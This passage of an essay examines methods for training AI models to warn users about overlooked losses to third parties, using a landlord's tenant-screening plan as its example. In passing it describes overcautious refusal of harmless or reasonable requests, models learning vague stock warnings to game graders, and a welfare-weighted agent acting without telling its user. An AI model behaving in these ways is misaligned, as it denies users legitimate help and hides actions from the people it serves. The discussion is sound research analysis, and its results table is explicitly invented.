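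Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override, so a landlord could presumably tell an agent not to report side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference.

These documents describe what the companies want, such as models that care about others. Developers still have to train the models to mention the relevant third parties consistently.

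### Written principles and self-critique

One way to train a model to raise third-party losses unasked is to have it correct its own answers. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and then rewrites the answer. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers so that it learns to give answers like these straight away.

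For the landlord's plan, the principle might be "Mention any serious loss to people outside the conversation that the user seems to have missed." The first draft praises the savings and suggests a faster launch. The critique points out that 1,000 wrongful rejections will leave some families homeless, and that councils house such families. The rewritten answer keeps the launch advice and adds two sentences about councils and human checks.

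In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices go into the reward model along with people's helpfulness ratings. The council's loss can then influence training even though no landlord raised it.

Bai and colleagues found that people judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human ratings alone, and about as helpful. The models were also less evasive and usually explained their objections to a request. But the study tested them on requests meant to draw out harmful answers, so it is unclear whether the method would lead a model to identify an overlooked council in an ordinary plan. Too much training also led to harsh replies and stock phrases assuring users that they were valued. Overtraining on a principle about third parties might similarly lead a model to add a stock line about the wider community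 to every plan.

More recent work suggests that written principles can affect behaviour well beyond the training examples. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small models on advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful help, though the training contained no such attempts. However, they also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often.

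Self-critique can't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that loses track of an affected person among irrelevant details, as some did in Kilov and colleagues' first study, may miss the same person when it reviews its own answer.

### Scoring answers against a list of affected parties

A developer can supply the missing knowledge by having people write a list of affected parties for each plan used in training. A second model, the grader, checks the chatbot's answer against the list and awards points. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring answers more common.

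Health advice provides a precedent. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, for which 262 doctors wrote detailed criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. Later that year, *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, used such criteria to reward models during training. These models did better on medical questions than models rewarded with a single overall rating, which shows that lists of criteria can work as rewards where doctors broadly agree on what a good answer contains. People are likely to agree less about which of a landlord's effects on strangers an AI should mention.

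The list also has to discourage false warnings. Suppose a correct warning earns one point and a false one costs *c* points. If the model thinks there is a probability *p* that a loss is real, mentioning it earns an average of:

p − (1 − p) × c

If a model gains one point for warning of a real third-party loss and loses *c* points for a false warning, a warning raises its expected score only when the probability *p* that the loss is real is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, the model scores best by naming everyone it can think of. The threshold is 20% with a penalty of a quarter of a point, 50% with one point, and 75% with three points. Serious losses should earn more points, so that the model mentions them at lower probabilities.

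An incomplete list can train the model to stop giving correct warnings. If the people who wrote the list didn't think of councils, for example, the grader will mark a correct warning about councils as false. Before penalising an unexpected warning, the developer should have somebody check whether it is true. Rejected applicants and housing officers should also help write the lists, for the same reason that an assessor would put them on a panel.

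Graders can also be too generous. If a response can earn the points for identifying losses to councils by saying "local services may face pressure", the model will learn to write vague sentences that fit almost any plan. Graders should award the points only if the response names the affected party, explains how the loss reaches them, and cites a fact in the plan that supports the warning.

### Adding other people's welfare to the reward

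Both of those methods train a model to say something. Reinforcement learning can also change what an agent does, by making other people's welfare part of its reward. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed an early version in *Be Considerate* (2022). While a task continues, the agent receives its ordinary reward, *r*, multiplied by a weight, α₁. When the task ends, it also receives a reward for the situation it leaves behind:

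Final reward = α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here *s′* is the situation at the end, and *V* is one estimate of how well other people will do from then on. Because it is uncertain which estimate is right, the agent multiplies each by its probability, *P(V)*, and adds the results. The weight α₂ sets how much other people's welfare counts, and γ slightly reduces rewards that come later.

Suppose an agent is choosing whether to let the tenant-screening software reject people automatically or have staff check all 20,000 rejections at £10 each. Assume that the checks prevent 80% of wrongful rejections and 80% of the councils' costs. For simplicity, α₁ and γ are both 1 and the agent is certain of the figures.

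| Option | Landlords | Everyone else | Reward if α₂ = 0 | Reward if α₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | +£6.0m | −£4.0m | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Software with human checks | +£5.8m | −£1.2m | 5.8 | 4.6 |

An agent that ignores everyone else's losses would skip the checks to save £0.2m. An agent with α₂ above about 0.07 would choose the checks, because it gives a pound lost by somebody else at least as much weight as 7p lost by the landlord. Even a little concern for outsiders can therefore change a decision when a cheap fix exists.

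Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds inspired by the game Minecraft. Agents that gave weight to others finished their own tasks in ways that left the others better able to do theirs. Researchers can give an agent reasonable estimates of everyone's future in a simple game, but nobody has such estimates for a council's housing budget. An agent whose estimates left out the council would ignore it whatever the value of α₂, the weight given to others.

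The method also gives the agent no reason to tell the user anything. An agent with a high enough α₂ might send every rejection to staff without mentioning it, and the landlord would discover the £0.2m bill later. Requiring the agent to propose the checks and wait for an answer would prevent this. The agent might even spend the landlord's money on helping strangers whom the software never affected. A developer could prevent that by giving no credit for leaving other people better off than they were at the baseline. Because the formula adds up other people's welfare, many small gains could still offset one family's large loss in the total.

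### Loyalty to the user

Landlords are unlikely to pay for an assistant that works for the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies agents that represent one person while talking to another whose interests may conflict. In one example, an agent selling a used car tells the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept. An agent trained simply to help whoever it is talking to could easily make that mistake.

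Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks of this kind. Nine failed in at most 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused reasonable requests from the person they represented. Li and Shi tried giving models a set of loyalty rules and training smaller models to imitate a larger one that followed such rules. Both methods reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. They suspect that this trade-off is a structural limit, but they tried only a few methods, so a better one may exist. Li works for a company that sells agents of this kind.

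Their results are a warning against training a model to be generally more protective of outsiders, since it might start refusing its own user. But a model that tells the landlord about the council reveals no secrets and leaves the landlord free to go ahead, which is very different from reporting the landlord to the council. A good accountant or architect would also tell a client this kind of thing.

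However, not every loss to an outsider deserves a mention. If the car's seller gets an extra £500, the buyer pays £500 more, but the seller already knows that and the buyer is there to haggle. The council's loss is different because the landlord may not know about it and nobody from the council is in the conversation. Developers could use those two conditions to train models to stay quiet about ordinary bargaining.

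The case is harder when the landlord already knows about the councils and tells the model not to mention them again. The landlord has the information needed to decide, and repeating the warning would be nagging, so the model should drop the subject unless the plan changes enough to make the loss much worse. But if the landlord asks for a report to the council that hides the cause of the extra families, loyalty doesn't justify writing it, because the model would be helping to deceive the people who bear the loss.

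### The cost of constant warnings

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false warnings if overlooked losses are rare. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 requests involve a serious loss that the user has missed, and a model warns about 90% of them but also about 10% of the other requests. It produces 18 useful warnings and 98 false ones, so about 84% are false. For half of its warnings to be right, the false-warning rate would have to fall below 2%.

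Hospitals have had trouble with excessive warnings for years. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Some of those alerts were wrong or irrelevant, and doctors were right to override them, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one.

Generic lists cause a similar problem. "Consider the impact on tenants, communities and vulnerable groups" applies to almost any housing plan, so it gives the landlord no useful information. It may even do harm by letting the landlord feel that somebody has dealt with the issue. A warning such as "About 200 of the families you wrongly reject may need council housing; checking rejections by hand would cost roughly £10 each" is longer but more useful, because it includes a specific step the landlord could take.

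### A test with planted losers

Researchers could test whether any of these training methods works on ordinary plans by giving the model plans that each contain a hidden loss to a third party and asking it only to improve them.

Writers would take everyday tasks, such as reducing missed appointments at a clinic or rerouting deliveries, and include facts that let a careful reader work out that an outsider loses. They wouldn't label the loss or use words such as "harm." Each task would have a second version in which one changed fact removes the loss, to catch models that give stock answers.

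A reply would count as finding the loser only if it named the affected party and correctly explained how they would lose out. A warning would count as a false alarm if it was factually wrong or if reviewers considered it too trivial to mention. People from the affected groups would read the plans beforehand and add any real losers the writers had missed.

Half of the test plans should come from fields that the training didn't cover. If a developer trained the model on housing and recruitment, the test might include plans for irrigation, shipping and school timetables. The researchers should also test the untrained model with one extra instruction, "Check who else could lose from this." If the instruction works as well as training, the developer doesn't need to pay for training.

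The last part would measure whether the warnings change decisions. Volunteers would play the decision-maker and earn a bonus based on the plan's profit, so that protecting an outsider costs them money. A random half would get the model's full reply, and the rest would get it with the warnings deleted. Each volunteer should handle 20 or more plans, because people may read the first warning carefully and ignore the fifteenth.

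Suppose researchers run the test on 100 plans with a planted loser and their 100 twins. They score a model before training, the same model after training, and another model that has learned to list everybody. Each loser found adds one point, and each false alarm subtracts a quarter of a point. All the results are invented.

| Result | Before training | Lists everybody | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
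| Losers found in familiar fields, out of 50 | 10 | 46 | 45 |
| Losers found in unfamiliar fields, out of 50 | 10 | 44 | 25 |
| False alarms across all 200 plans | 10 | 600 | 30 |
| Share of warnings that were right | 67% | 13% | 70% |
| Score | 17.5 | −60 | 62.5 |
| Decisions that reduced the planted loss, out of 100 | 8 | 12 | 35 |
| Needless changes to the twins, out of 100 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

The trained model's score is 70 − (30 × 0.25) = 62.5. The model that lists everybody finds the most people who would lose out, but it has the worst score and improves few decisions because volunteers stop reading.

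The trained model finds 90% of losers in familiar fields but only 50% in unfamiliar ones, a weakness that the overall score of 62.5 doesn't show. With 50 plans in each group, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. The model has probably learned, in part, that housing plans tend to affect councils, without learning to trace effects in general. Even so, 50% is much better than the 20% it found before training.

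The trained model found 70 losers, but volunteers reduced the loss in only 35 plans. If volunteers who saw the replies without warnings reduced it in five, the warnings account for about 30 of the 35. Volunteers who saw a warning but didn't reduce the loss may have ignored a good warning or decided that the fix cost more than it saved. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers should compare the cost of each available fix with the loss it would prevent. In the tenant-screening example, a volunteer who turned down the human checks would save landlords £0.2m and cost everyone else £2.8m.
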